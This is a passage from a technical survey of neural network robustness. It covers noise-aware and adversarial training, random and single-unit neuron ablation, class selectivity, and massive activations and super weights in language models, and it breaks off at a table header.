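Training can also use random perturbations instead of adversarial ones. *Probing the Robustness of Large Language Models Safety to Latent Perturbations* (2025) adds random vectors of a fixed size at the most vulnerable layers and trains the model for only 20 steps to keep its original response. The method then blends the new weights with the old ones to preserve the model's general abilities.

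A search over hidden activations can find states that no prompt could produce, so some of this training may guard against impossible attacks. A prompt can also move the activations further than the size limit on the training perturbations allows. A model that withstands bounded perturbations may therefore still be vulnerable to real jailbreaks, and only tests with actual prompts can show how well the training protects against them.

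### When adversarial training makes noise worse

Making a network more robust to attacks can make it less robust to hardware noise. *On Noise Stability and Robustness of Adversarially Trained Networks on NVM Crossbars* (Tao, Roy and colleagues, 2021) simulated analog chips that store weights as electrical conductances. Voltages represent the activations, and the currents add up to give each neuron's sum. Wire resistance and other imperfections distort these sums at every layer.

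They compared ordinary ResNets with versions trained on attacked images, using clean test images for both. The adversarially trained networks lost more accuracy when they moved from exact digital hardware to the simulated chip:

| Simulated chip | Average loss, ordinary training | Average loss, adversarial training | Largest loss, adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 × 32 crossbar | 3.4 points | 6.2 points | 12.4 points |
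| 64 × 64 crossbar | 6.4 points | 10.3 points | 20.1 points |

The adversarially trained networks also had a lower signal-to-noise ratio in their later layers. Tao and colleagues traced this partly to smaller layer cushions, meaning that these layers stretched the signal less relative to random noise. In one network, they found that the interlayer cushion between the last two convolutional layers fell only from 0.1325 to 0.1304, which is too small a change to explain much of the drop in the ratio.

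The 1,000-coordinate layer from the beginning of this section shows how a defence against attacks can have this effect. If training reduces the largest gain from 3 to 1, the worst attack keeps its original size instead of tripling, but a random error still shrinks to 30% of its size, compared with 31% before. If the signal also lies along the stretched coordinate, it becomes three times weaker, so the random error is nearly three times as large relative to the signal. This would be consistent with the smaller cushions and the reduced gain in all directions after training on attacked inputs.

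An analog chip's errors can also help against an attacker. When the attacker calculated the gradient for hardware without these errors and the attack was stronger than those used in training, the errors raised accuracy under multi-step attacks by 5 to 10 points. Earlier work that Tao and colleagues cite found that this benefit shrinks considerably once the attacker has access to the chip.

### Training with random noise

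The obvious remedy for random noise is to train the network with it. For small noise, this is roughly equivalent to penalising the network for large average gains. It may do little against an adversary because it doesn't specifically target the worst direction.

Tarawneh trained networks with the same relative noise in the weights and activations that they would face in testing, then measured how much it raised the noise floor, the level at which accuracy falls halfway to chance. In shallow networks, the floor rose by a factor of about 1.8 to 2.2. In deeper ones, the benefit was smaller:

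| Network | Gain in a shallow version | Gain in a deep version |
|---|---|---|
| Plain, fully connected | About 1.9 | 1.02 at 24 layers |
| Fully connected, residual, depth-scaled branches | 2.2 at 8 layers | 1.9 at 64 layers |
| Image transformer, pre-norm | 2.0 at 2 layers | 1.67 at 16 layers |
| Convolutional, residual, unscaled branches | 2.0 at 8 layers | 1.0 at 64 layers |
| The same with twice the training time | 1.95 at 8 layers | 1.44 at 64 layers |

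The result for plain networks comes from pictures of clothing. On handwritten digits, the gain at 24 layers was 1.00. Noise-aware training raised the floor in shallow plain networks but also made it fall faster with depth. Each doubling of depth lowered the floor by about half after noise-aware training, compared with about 38% after ordinary training.

Some of the lost benefit may reflect too little training, since doubling the training time restored about half of it in the convolutional network. The plain networks were less accurate at 24 layers even without noise, but their gain had already fallen to 1.3 at 16 layers, where accuracy was still stable. Tarawneh did not test noise-aware training on large language models.

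### Which layers become less sensitive?

Tarawneh injected 1% relative noise into the weights and activations of one layer at a time, in plain fully connected networks with 4 to 24 layers, to see where the training helped. A layer's sensitivity q is its contribution to the squared amplification G².

After ordinary training, the hidden layers were about equally sensitive, each with a q of roughly 2 to 3. With a q of 2.5, 1% noise in any one hidden layer changes the logits by about 1.6%. Sensitivity varied much more between layers in the weight-noise experiment of Raghu and colleagues, where the first layer was far more fragile than the fifth. The two experiments used different networks and different kinds of noise, and Tarawneh scaled the noise to each layer's own weights and activations.

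We would expect equal sensitivity if relative errors neither grow nor shrink much as they pass through the layers. A separate test with 6-bit rounding supports this. Each layer of an ordinary plain network multiplied the inherited error by 1.01 to 1.05. After noise-aware training, the factor was 0.96 to 0.98, so inherited errors shrank slightly at each layer.

Tarawneh had considered two explanations for why the benefit of noise-aware training shrinks in deep networks. Training might repair only a few layers, or it might mainly improve the late ones. The layer map contradicts both explanations, because training lowered the sensitivity of every layer by a factor of two to five and improved the last third of the network least.

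The total reduction in the amplification G was also similar at every depth, a factor of 1.6 to 1.8. If the noise floor depended only on G, it should have risen by the same factor. The theory treats the product of the floor and G as constant, but the ratio of this product to its value after ordinary training fell with depth, from 1.03 at 4 layers to 0.59 at 24 layers.

The benefit therefore disappears at high noise levels, where the small-error rule no longer applies. The calculation is approximate because the networks used for the layer map were trained at one noise level per depth, while the measured gains come from networks trained separately at each noise level. In a test with 1% noise, the 24-layer plain network would appear clearly more robust after noise-aware training, even though the noise level at which it breaks down has hardly changed.

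## What happens when neurons are removed at random?

Ablation silences a few neurons completely, whereas noise disturbs every neuron in a layer a little. The damage from ablating neurons at random shows how much the network depends on a typical neuron. The test requires no theory about which neurons matter, so it also serves as a baseline for more selective methods.

### The procedure

1. Run the intact network on a test set and store its predictions.
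2. Choose a layer and draw k of its neurons at random.
3. Set their activations to zero and run the test set again.
4. Record the accuracy and the label flip rate.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for many draws and for several values of k.
6. Plot the damage against k, including the spread over draws.

In a common variant called cumulative ablation, the experimenter shuffles the neurons once and removes them in that order, measuring along the way. Each ordering gives a complete curve, but the points on it are not independent, because an important neuron removed early is missing from every later measurement.

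Once a whole layer of a plain network is at zero, the later layers receive the same numbers for every image, so the network gives every image the same label. With ten equally common classes, the curve therefore ends at 10% accuracy and a label flip rate of about 90%. Networks differ in how quickly they reach these values as more neurons are removed.

### Do early layers matter more?

Hu and colleagues used random ablation to check their amplification coefficients, which were larger in the early layers. They fixed randomly chosen neurons at 0, in one layer at a time, and counted the inputs whose predicted label changed. They used the same sigmoid and tanh networks whose coefficients they had plotted.

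They plotted the percentage of flipped labels for each layer and present the plot as verification that a small perturbation does more harm in an early layer than in a late one. Their discussion doesn't give the percentages or the number of draws, so it supports at most the ranking of the layers by harm, not the exponential differences they expected.

The large step to zero is also harsher for sigmoid neurons than for tanh neurons. Suppose a sigmoid neuron's activation is spread evenly between 0 and 1. Zeroing it changes it by 0.58 (root mean square), twice its standard deviation. Three quarters of the mean squared change comes from losing the average value of 0.5, which the neuron sends to the next layer whatever the input. A tanh neuron spread evenly between −1 and 1 also changes by 0.58, but this is one standard deviation because its average is zero. So ablating a sigmoid neuron removes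 information and also shifts the sums in the next layer, much as changing that layer's biases would.

Hu and colleagues' two networks have different activation functions, but they were also trained on different data, so we couldn't attribute a difference between their flip rates to the activation function alone.

Comparing layers within one network avoids that problem, but the size of the change in activations can still vary. Zeroing sigmoid neurons that average 0.8 is a larger change than zeroing neurons that average 0.2. If the first layer has larger activations, removing its neurons will flip more labels even if the later layers don't amplify anything. A closer test of the coefficients would be to multiply the chosen activations by 0.99 instead of 0, then divide the change in the logits by the change in the activations.

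Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, also found that removing single ReLU neurons did more harm in early layers than in later ones. This held in all three image classifiers they tested. In two of these networks, the early layers were also narrower. The CIFAR-10 network had 64 channels in its first layer and 512 in its last, so a single channel made up 1.6% of the first layer but only 0.2% of the last. The third network, which classified handwritten digits, had 128 units in each of its two hidden layers, so width can't explain its result.

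I think removing early neurons probably does more harm in plain, fully connected networks. Neither experiment shows that this is because errors grow with depth.

### Networks that memorise break sooner

Morcos and colleagues used random ablation mainly to study memorisation. A network can fit its training images by learning what the images in each class have in common, or by memorising a label for each image. They expected memorising to take up more of the network's capacity, so that random ablation would be more likely to remove something the network needs.

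The researchers shuffled some or all of the training labels to force networks to memorise. They did this for a fully connected network on handwritten digits, an 11-layer convolutional network on CIFAR-10 and a 50-layer residual network on ImageNet. Then they removed units cumulatively, in ten random orders, from all the hidden layers of the fully connected network but only the last three layers of the other two. They set the units to zero because replacing them with their average activation did more damage, at least on CIFAR-10.

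The score was accuracy on the training images, since no network can predict shuffled labels for new ones. All the accuracy curves began near 100% and fell to chance as neurons were removed. Accuracy fell after significantly fewer removals in networks trained on shuffled labels than in networks trained on true labels, although a larger share of shuffled labels did not always mean an earlier fall.

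Decision boundaries may explain this better than individual neurons do. A network that has memorised an arbitrary label for an image has probably put a boundary close to that image, so almost any disturbance can flip the label. A second experiment by Morcos and colleagues fits this explanation. They added random noise to all the units of the digit and CIFAR-10 networks, scaled to each unit's normal variation, and the memorising networks were again more sensitive. Comparing the networks' gaps between the two highest logits before ablation would show how much of the difference comes from images lying close to a boundary.

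The pattern also appeared without shuffled labels. Morcos and colleagues trained 200 networks of the same design on the true CIFAR-10 labels, varying only the initial weights, the order of the data and the learning rate. The five networks that generalised best withstood the removal of more neurons than the five that generalised worst. The networks fell into distinct clusters, and even within clusters, the more robust networks tended to generalise better. But the learning rate could have influenced both robustness and generalisation, which may be the only reason they were linked.

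### Using the curve to detect overfitting

An ablation curve needs only training data, so it could help detect overfitting when no images can be set aside for a test set. Morcos and colleagues summarised each curve by the area under it, which is the average accuracy over all removal fractions. In a network trained on digits, the area began to fall when the training and test losses started to diverge. In a CIFAR-10 network, the rank correlation between the area and the test loss during training was −0.73.

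They also tried using the area to choose training settings. They trained 192 CIFAR-10 networks, two for each of 96 combinations of learning rate and batch size. The rank correlation between area and test accuracy was 0.91. They then drew random subsets of 48 settings and picked the one with the largest area:

| Picked setting was among | Largest area | Blind guess |
|---|---|---|
| The best 1 | 13% | 2% |
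| The best 5 | 83% | 10% |
| The best 10 | 98% | 21% |

On average, the chosen setting's test accuracy was only about one percentage point below that of the best setting. However, some of the correlation may be trivial, because a setting that trains the network badly produces both a curve that starts low and poor test accuracy. Morcos and colleagues call these proof-of-principle experiments and say that harder datasets still need testing.

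Morcos and Barrett (2018), in *Understanding deep learning through neuron deletion*, propose using the same test to find out whether a network relies on memorisation to "cheat". This would require a reference curve from a similar network that is known to generalise, because the curve also depends on the network's width and training method.

### Dropout and batch normalisation

Dropout removes random neurons during training, so we might expect networks trained with it to lose accuracy more slowly when neurons are removed afterwards. Morcos and colleagues trained digit networks with 2,048 units per layer and dropout rates of 10%, 20% and 30%, on either true or fully shuffled labels. All of them lost little accuracy until the share of removed units reached the dropout rate. Beyond that point, the networks trained on shuffled labels soon began to fail, while those trained on true labels kept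 much more of their accuracy, by about the same amount at every dropout rate.

Morcos and colleagues suggest that a memorising network can withstand the loss of units by storing copies of the same information. If it keeps three copies and loses 10% of its units at random, all three copies disappear in one case in 1,000. If it loses half of its units, they all disappear in one case in eight. Training with dropout encourages enough copies to withstand the dropout rate used in training, but gives no incentive for more.

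Batch normalisation had a clearer benefit. CIFAR-10 networks trained with it were consistently and substantially more robust than those trained without it, across four training runs with ten removal orders each.

Some redundancy exists even without dropout. Barrett and colleagues cite a study in which researchers could predict most of a network's parameters from about 5% of them without much loss of performance. This helps explain why removing a few random neurons usually has so little effect.

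### What an average over draws can hide

The mean damage over random draws estimates the damage to expect from losing k neurons. That may be nearly all an engineer needs to predict how random defects will affect a chip. But the mean doesn't show whether most draws cause about that much damage or a few cause nearly all of it.

Suppose that 3 of a layer's 300 neurons are critical. Losing one or more of them costs 80 points of accuracy, and losing any of the others costs nothing. The chance that 30 random neurons include at least one critical neuron is

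1 − (270 × 269 × 268)/(300 × 299 × 298) ≈ 27%

The table gives the results for smaller removals as well.

| Neurons removed | Draws that collapse | Mean loss | Median loss | Chance that ten draws all miss the collapse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0.8 points | 0 | 90% |
| 3 | 3% | 2.4 points | 0 | 74% |
| 10 | 10% | 7.8 points | 0 | 36% |
| 30 | 27% | 21.7 points | 0 | 4% |

A mean loss of 2.4 points, though small, can come from a layer where removing three random neurons occasionally causes a collapse, or from one where it always causes a 2.4-point loss. The standard deviation is about 14 points in the first layer and zero in the second, but it only distinguishes them if the sample includes a collapse. Ten draws usually don't include one, and the experimenter needs about 100 for a 95% chance of seeing at least one. A report of random ablation should therefore give the number of draws,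 the spread and the worst result alongside the mean.

Averaging can also make sudden failures look gradual. If we remove this layer's neurons one by one, accuracy drops by 80 points as soon as we remove the first critical neuron. That neuron comes at a different point in each random order, so the average accuracy over many orders falls smoothly, with half of the full loss occurring after about 60 removals. Plotting the individual curves would show the sudden drops.

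An experimenter can also use random draws to identify the critical neurons by recording which neurons each draw removes. In 100 draws of 30 neurons, the network collapses in about 27. A critical neuron appears in about ten of those and in none of the harmless draws. An ordinary neuron appears in two or three of the draws that cause collapse and about seven of the harmless ones. This method works less well when damage depends on combinations of neurons.

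### Random removal in language models

Researchers now remove random neurons from language models mostly to show that removing the neurons they selected does more damage. Ji, Chen and colleagues (2026) made this comparison in 19 openly available models in *Tiny Brains, Giant Impact*. They also removed more and more random neurons from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct until it failed completely. They counted every row or column of the attention and feed-forward weight matrices as a neuron, and they measured the damage partly by perplexity. A perplexity of 12 means the model is on average as uncertain about the next token as if it were choosing among 12 equally likely ones.

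| Random neurons removed (nominal share) | General knowledge (MMLU) | Mathematics (Math500) | Perplexity on web text |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.3% | 49.6% | 11.8 |
| 64 (0.01%) | 73.9% | 51.0% | 11.7 |
| 1,408 (0.1%) | 70.5% | 47.8% | 12.0 |
| 4,288 (0.3%) | 69.8% | 40.4% | 12.3 |
| 8,576 (0.6%) | 57.9% | 22.0% | 14.9 |
| 14,272 (1%) | 49.7% | 13.0% | 19.0 |
| 43,136 (3%) | 21.4% | 0% | 142 |
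| 144,064 (10%) | 0% | 0% | 7,910 |

The model's mathematics score fell first. Removing 0.3% of the neurons lowered it by 9 points but lowered the general knowledge score by fewer than 2. Perplexity hardly changed, so measuring it alone would not have revealed this damage.

The general-knowledge questions are multiple choice with four options, so guessing would score 25%. A score of 0% means the model no longer gave usable answers.

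Ji and colleagues don't report how much these results vary, which seems to matter. Accuracy in mathematics was 10.6% after 11,392 neurons were removed but 13.0% after 14,272 were removed. At that stage, the choice of neurons or noise in the test made as much difference as removing nearly 3,000 more neurons.

In the comparison across models, they removed as many neurons at random as were in their selected set, at most 0.24% of the total. They conclude that this typically leaves accuracy close to normal. That holds for most of the scores, but not for mathematics in some model families. The seven models from the Qwen3 and DeepSeek-R1 families lost 14 to 37 points on Math500, while the other twelve lost at most 6. Qwen3-8B fell from 94.2% to 63.8% after losing 126 random neurons, though its general knowledge score barely changed.

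An unlucky choice of neurons could explain one such result, but it is unlikely to explain seven. These families tend to write long chains of reasoning before they answer, so a small disturbance has many more tokens in which to cause a mistake. Counting errors by answer length would test this explanation.

Ji and colleagues also drew all the random neurons from one type of weight matrix at a time. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the largest loss came from removing neurons in the attention keys, the vectors that determine how well tokens match. The mathematics score fell from 74.8% to 62.8%. Such models have far fewer key neurons than feed-forward neurons, so removing the same number takes out a larger share of the key neurons. In one case, removing feed-forward neurons raised the general-knowledge score from 75.7% to 79.5%, so differences of a few points probably mean little.

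In *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs*, Qin, Yu and colleagues (2025) removed random neurons from the up-projection, the part of the feed-forward branch that widens the vector, and repeated each removal 100 times. The table gives their mean perplexity on encyclopedia text and the standard deviation across the 100 draws.

| Model | Intact | 10 removed | 100 removed | 1,000 removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
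| Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct | 18.16 | 18.18 ± 0.02 | 18.37 ± 0.11 | 20.5 ± 0.3 |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 17.92 | 17.92 ± 0.01 | 18.31 ± 1.15 | 112.8 ± 191.4 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 13.47 | 13.47 ± 0.004 | 13.79 ± 0.97 | 24.7 ± 19.0 |

In the Qwen model, 1,000 removals did nearly the same modest damage every time. In the 1-billion-parameter Llama model, the standard deviation was larger than the mean. Perplexity can't fall below 1, so a few draws must have done far more damage than the rest. For example, four draws in five could have left the model unharmed while the fifth raised its perplexity to about 500.

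Given this mean and standard deviation, at least one of the 100 random draws must have raised perplexity above 430, or 24 times the intact value. That is a collapse by the standard Qin and colleagues use when they search for critical neurons, where they treat a tenfold rise as catastrophic. However, they describe the results of random removal as moderate drift without any collapse.

The fragile part also differs between models. When Qin and colleagues removed 1,000 random attention neurons instead, perplexity rose much less than before in the 1-billion-parameter Llama model (to 28.2 ± 10.3) but much more in the Qwen model (to 28.3 ± 14.8).

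In three models with 70 to 72 billion parameters, perplexity reportedly rose gradually as up to 1,000 random neurons were removed. The perplexity curves are averages over ten trials, so they could hide sudden jumps in individual trials.

Percentages from different studies are hard to compare because researchers count neurons differently. Ji and colleagues count about 1.2 million in Llama-3.1-8B. The percentages Qin and colleagues report imply about 226 million in Llama-3-8B, a model of the same size. The number of neurons removed and the matrices they came from are more informative than the percentage.

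Random removal is especially unlikely to reveal neurons that are critical only in combination. In Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, Qin and colleagues found four neurons whose joint removal raised perplexity from 18 to 1.6 million, but removing any three left it below 25. Removing 1% of all neurons at random would include all four only once in 100 million trials.

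## Which individual neurons matter most to the predictions?

The rare collapses under random removal show that some neurons matter far more than a typical one. The direct way to find them is to remove each neuron on its own and rank the neurons by the damage that results. With N neurons, this takes N + 1 runs through the test set, which is quick for a small classifier but impractical for a language model with a million neurons. The ranking also depends on how damage is scored, which accounts for much of the disagreement about which neurons matter.

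### Removing one unit at a time

Meyes and colleagues removed each of the 20 units in the first hidden layer of their digit network, which was 94.6% accurate when intact. The table shows four of them.

| Removed unit | Loss of overall accuracy | Digits that suffered |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 44.5 points | 1, 4, 7 and 9 by more than 80 points each, 6 and 8 by around 30 |
| 20 | 14.6 points | Mainly 1, 6 and 9 |
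| 19 | 11.6 points | Mainly 1 |
| 6 | 1.4 points | None in particular |

Units 11, 13 and 18 mattered about as little as unit 6. The digit 1 makes up about 11% of the test images, so removing a unit used only for this digit can't lower overall accuracy by much more than 11 points, even if the network then misclassifies every 1. A ranking by overall accuracy therefore favours units used for several digits.

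Meyes and colleagues also removed pairs of units from this layer, which has 190 possible pairs. If two units do unrelated jobs, removing both should reduce accuracy by about the sum of the two individual losses. Some pairs caused a larger drop than that, most of all units 4 and 16. For one pair, the network misclassified more than half of the sixes only when both units were missing. The two units were probably backups for each other, and removing one unit at a time understates the importance of such units. Gains from removing a pair can also exceed the sum of the individual gains. Removing units 5 and 10 together improved accuracy on the digit 5 by 5.2 points, compared with 3.1 and 0.5 points separately.

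A layer of 20 units has little room for redundancy. In the much larger VGG-19, trained on ImageNet, Meyes and colleagues removed groups of similar filters, up to a quarter of a layer at a time. Removing 10% of a layer's filters reduced accuracy far more in two of the deeper layers than in any other. But even after these layers had lost 25% of their filters, one pass of retraining brought accuracy back to within a point of the original. Units can therefore be important to a trained network's predictions and still be easy to replace through retraining.

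### Are selective neurons the important ones?

Unit 19 is easy to interpret because it seems to serve a single digit. Researchers often look for such selective units when they try to explain how a network works, on the assumption that the network relies on them. Morcos and colleagues tested this assumption. They averaged each unit's activation over the test images of each class and calculated a class selectivity index:

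selectivity = (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest)

Here μ_max is the unit's average activation for the class that activates it most, and μ_rest is its average over all other classes. Because ReLU activations are never negative, the index ranges from 0, for a unit that responds equally to all classes, to 1, for a unit that responds to only one class. A unit that averages 3 on pictures of cats and 1 on everything else scores (3 − 1)/(3 + 1) = 0.5.

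The selectivity index does not measure how much a unit's activation reveals about the class. Suppose there are ten classes, and a unit's activation is 2 for every image from five of them and 0 for every other image. The unit separates the two halves perfectly, but its mean activation over the other nine classes, μ_rest, is 0.89, so its selectivity is only 0.38.

Morcos and colleagues removed units one at a time and compared the rise in test loss with each unit's selectivity. In the digit network, the rank correlation was 0.095, so selectivity barely predicted a unit's importance, and many highly selective units had very little effect. In the CIFAR-10 network it was −0.428, so more selective units tended to matter less. There was also no evidence that selective units mattered more in the ImageNet network. Replacing selectivity with mutual information, which also counts information about several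 classes, gave similar results.

Depth could account for some of the negative correlation between a unit's selectivity and the damage from removing it. Selectivity increased towards the output while the damage decreased, so pooling all the layers would produce a negative correlation even if the two were unrelated within each layer. When Morcos and colleagues calculated the correlation for each layer separately, most of the negative relationship came from the early layers, and the later layers showed none.

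Batch normalisation made networks more robust to the random removal of units, and also made the units less selective. Morcos and colleagues suggested that highly selective units might even harm performance, and warned that explaining a network through its most selective units could be misleading.

### Losses that overall accuracy hides

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, replied that the damage score was the problem. They trained AlexNet and an 18-layer ResNet on ImageNet and on Places, a set of photographs of 365 kinds of scene. Then they removed single units and measured the accuracy on each class.

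One unit in AlexNet's last convolutional layer responded to beds. Removing it lowered overall accuracy on Places only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but lowered accuracy on youth hostels by 23 points and on bedrooms by 15. Removing another unit lowered accuracy on waterfalls by 50 points. With 365 classes, a 23-point loss in one class changes overall accuracy by only 0.06 points. For more than half of the units in that layer, removing the unit lowered accuracy on at least one class by over 10 points, but no single removal lowered overall accuracy by as much as one point.

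Zhou and colleagues confirmed that removing highly selective units lowered overall accuracy less than removing less selective ones, but lowered accuracy more on the class most affected. The sum of the absolute values of a unit's incoming weights was a useful predictor of both effects.

They also removed units one after another, each time choosing the unit whose removal would most lower accuracy on a given class. Averaged over all classes, the first five removals lowered accuracy on that class by about 28 points, and the first ten by more than 40. Removing random units made a negligible difference.

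### Units compared with rotated directions

Picking the worst of 365 classes after each removal exaggerates the damage, because some class will do badly by chance. To test whether the units were special, Zhou and colleagues repeated the experiment with random directions. They multiplied a layer's activations by a random rotation, set one of the new coordinates to zero, and rotated back. Without the zeroing, rotating back would restore the original activations exactly.

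Suppose a layer has two units, and an image of a bedroom produces activations of (3, 0) while an image of a waterfall produces (0, 3). Removing the first unit turns the bedroom into (0, 0) and leaves the waterfall unchanged. Rotating the axes by 45° gives new coordinates that each mix both units equally. Removing the first new coordinate turns the bedroom into (1.5, −1.5) and the waterfall into (−1.5, 1.5) in the original coordinates, so both classes lose part of their signal.

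In both AlexNet and ResNet18, removing a unit did more damage to the worst-affected class than removing a rotated direction. Removing a unit also reduced overall accuracy more, but that difference was tiny. The worst-affected class was selected the same way for units and rotated directions, so chance can't explain the greater damage to that class from removing units. The result supports the claim that trained networks store some class information in individual units and don't spread it evenly over all directions.

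How much individual neurons specialise in particular classes depends on the training. Adding batch normalisation, or dropout that removes whole channels, reduced the largest drops in class accuracy caused by removing a unit. Dropout in AlexNet's last convolutional layer also made removing units from the layer before it more damaging to class accuracy, so some of the specialisation seems to have moved to that earlier layer.

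The two sets of results are compatible because selective units matter to particular classes, which hardly shows in an average over hundreds of classes. But Zhou and colleagues tested networks whose units were already selective, so their tests couldn't show whether a network needs selective units at all.

In *Selectivity considered harmful*, Leavitt and Morcos (2020) added a term to the training loss that rewarded or penalised selectivity. In a 20-layer ResNet trained on CIFAR-10, they could reduce selectivity by a factor of 2.5 without losing test accuracy, and almost to zero while losing about 2 points. Reducing it in ResNet18 raised accuracy on a smaller version of ImageNet by more than 2 points. Training for more selectivity lowered accuracy in every network they tried. A network with selective units relies on them for certain classes, but training can produce a network that does about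 as well with far fewer of them.

### Estimating importance without removing every unit

The estimate of a neuron's importance that takes the least computation is the average size of its activation, which one run gives for all neurons. It doesn't account for what later layers do with the activation. Suppose a network needs neuron D and at least one of neurons A and B to predict correctly, while neuron C is always very active but has no influence. Damage is 1 if removing neurons makes the prediction wrong.

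| Neuron | Activation | Damage when removed alone | Average damage over all removal orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 1/6 |
| B | 1 | 0 | 1/6 |
| C | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| D | 0.5 | 1 | 2/3 |

Activation size puts the useless neuron first and the essential one last.

The first-order estimate multiplies each activation by the gradient of the loss with respect to it. This product is the slope that Mozer and Smolensky calculated with their imaginary gates, and a single backward pass gives it for every unit. The estimate fails when the slope at the current activation poorly predicts the effect of setting the activation to zero. Suppose a network chooses between two classes, and a neuron with activation a puts the correct one ahead by 10a logits. At a = 1, the network is almost certain, so a small change in a hardly affects the loss, and the estimated increase in loss from removing the neuron is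 0.00045. Actually removing it leaves the two classes tied and raises the loss by 0.69, about 1,500 times the estimate.

The amplification coefficient of Hu and colleagues ignores cancellation. It also describes an error of fixed size, regardless of how large the neuron's own activation is, so a neuron that is almost always at zero can have a large coefficient even though removing it rarely changes anything. Multiplying the coefficient by the neuron's typical activation would fix this, but the result would still rely on the slope.

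Meyes and colleagues compared the distribution of each unit's incoming weights before and after training, in 20 further digit networks with 400 first-layer units in total. Removing a unit generally did more damage the more this distribution had changed. The incoming weights of units 6, 11, 13 and 18 had barely changed in the original network. But a unit can learn a great deal without changing the distribution, by exchanging weights among its inputs.

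None of these estimates handles neurons that back each other up well. Ghorbani and Zou introduced Neuron Shapley in 2020 to address this problem. A neuron's Shapley value is the damage caused by its removal when all the neurons are removed one by one in a random order, averaged over all orders. In the example, A and B each receive a sixth because each is sometimes removed after the other. Ghorbani and Zou found that removing the 30 filters with the highest values destroyed Inception-v3's accuracy on ImageNet.

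Calculating the values exactly would take too much computation for a real network, since even ten neurons can be removed in 3.6 million orders. Researchers instead estimate them from a sample of orders, and Ghorbani and Zou used an algorithm that devotes most of the sampling to the neurons likely to rank highest. The average also includes networks that have already lost most of their neurons, and a neuron's role in those may have little to do with its role in the intact network.

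### Massive activations in language models

No single unit in AlexNet mattered much to overall accuracy. But several research groups have found that a language model, despite having far more neurons, can depend on a few values to work at all.

Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, found that a few activations in the residual stream were far larger than the rest when models processed ordinary text. In LLaMA2-7B, the two largest were around 2,600 and 1,500, while the median was 0.2. These large activations always appeared in the same two channels, at the first token and at the first full stop or line break. They emerged suddenly at layer 2 and stayed almost constant until layer 30, near the end of the model.

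The researchers set these activations to a fixed value at the layer where they first appeared, then ran the rest of the model as usual. In LLaMA2-7B, they changed at most four values.

| Change | Mean accuracy, LLaMA2-7B | Mean accuracy, LLaMA2-13B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68.95% | 71.94% |
| Massive activations set to zero | 36.75% | 37.50% |
| Massive activations set to their average | 68.94% | 71.92% |

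Zeroing the same number of median-sized activations did no harm. But setting 0.2 to zero is a far smaller change than setting 2,600 to zero, so a random error with the same norm as the removed activations would be a fairer control.

The result for the average is more informative. A massive activation hardly varies with the text, so it can't carry much information about it. Sun and colleagues conclude that it acts as a bias, a constant that the later layers depend on. In the layers after the massive activations appear, the attention branches also give most of their weight to the tokens that contain them. Normalisation probably adds to the damage when the massive activations are removed. They make up almost the whole length of the first token's vector, so without them, normalisation makes the rest of the vector much larger than the later branches normally receive.

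### A single weight

*The Super Weight in Large Language Models* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) traces these activations to individual weights. In the feed-forward branch, the up-projection widens a vector, and a second matrix, the down-projection, narrows it again for the residual stream. In layer 2 of Llama-7B, one inner neuron has a large activation. A single large weight in the down-projection, which the paper calls a super weight, multiplies this activation further and writes the result to one channel of the stream.

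| Version of Llama-7B | Mean accuracy | Perplexity on encyclopedia text |
|---|---|---|
| Intact | 70.1% | 5.7 |
| Super weight set to zero | 35.1% | 1,211 |
| 7,000 other largest weights set to zero | 69.2% | 6.1 |
| Super weight set to zero, massive activation restored | 50.1% | 721 |

The comparison uses 7,000 other large weights, some of them larger than the super weight, which makes it a more demanding test than a comparison with random weights. Restoring the massive activation recovered only a little over 40% of the lost accuracy, so the super weight must also act in other ways, perhaps through its smaller effect on the other tokens.

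Without the super weight, the model favoured common words and punctuation. Given "Summer is hot. Winter is", the intact model assigned "cold" a probability of 81.4%. Without that weight, the most probable next word was "the", at 9.0%.

Yu and colleagues found between one and six super weights in each of the models they list, all in down-projections. Most are in layers 1 to 4, but Llama-30B also has one in layer 10, and OLMo-7B has two more in layers 7 and 24. Yu and colleagues describe the layer as always early, while Apple's *The Super Weight*, a shorter summary of the same work, more accurately places the weights "typically" in an early layer.

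Mao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models*, traced massive activations to a single channel in the input to the feed-forward branch, which controls whether they appear. Once the channel's value passes a certain level, the branch's output grows roughly with the square of that value and takes the form of a few columns of the down-projection. Like massive activations, these columns have a few very large entries. A moderate value in this channel can therefore produce an enormous activation after a single layer.

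### Size alone doesn't identify the critical weights

*Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training* (Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag, 2026) reports a replication in which setting the published super weights of five models to zero made all five models collapse. Perplexity rose 3,663-fold in OLMo-1B and about 4,400-fold in OLMo-7B. Accuracy on multiple-choice science questions fell almost to chance in OLMo-1B but only from 73.3% to 60.5% in OLMo-7B. A multiple-choice test can miss much of the damage because choosing among four given answers is easier than writing text.

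Subramanian and colleagues removed the largest weights in five other models, with no measurable effect. They take this as evidence that not every language model depends on super weights. A simpler explanation is that selecting weights by size found the wrong ones. Yu and colleagues found super weights by looking for spikes in the activations entering and leaving the down-projections, and three of the five models are versions of models in which Qin and colleagues found critical neurons.

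Subramanian and colleagues also trained only the largest weights of the OLMo models and froze everything else. Accuracy fell to chance, whether they trained 100 weights or 8,192. When they instead trained 4,096 weights at random positions in the down-projections of OLMo-1B, accuracy rose from 60.7% to 64.2%. How much damage removing a weight causes is therefore a poor guide to whether to train it, although most of the large weights in this experiment were probably not critical.

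The effect of removing the largest channel also varies widely between models. *Layer Collapse in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) reports that the diffusion language model LLaDA-8B produced only repeated words after losing one channel that was much larger than all others. In Llama-3.1-8B, where several channels have similar sizes, removing the largest lowered accuracy by only 4% on a small set of school mathematics problems.

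### A handful of neurons

Qin and colleagues used the random removals described in the previous section as a baseline for a targeted search in 21 models. They added strong random noise to the embeddings of a 30-token text and measured how much each neuron's activation changed, averaged over 100 draws. They then removed neurons in order of this average change until perplexity had risen tenfold.

| Model | Neurons removed | Perplexity before | Perplexity after |
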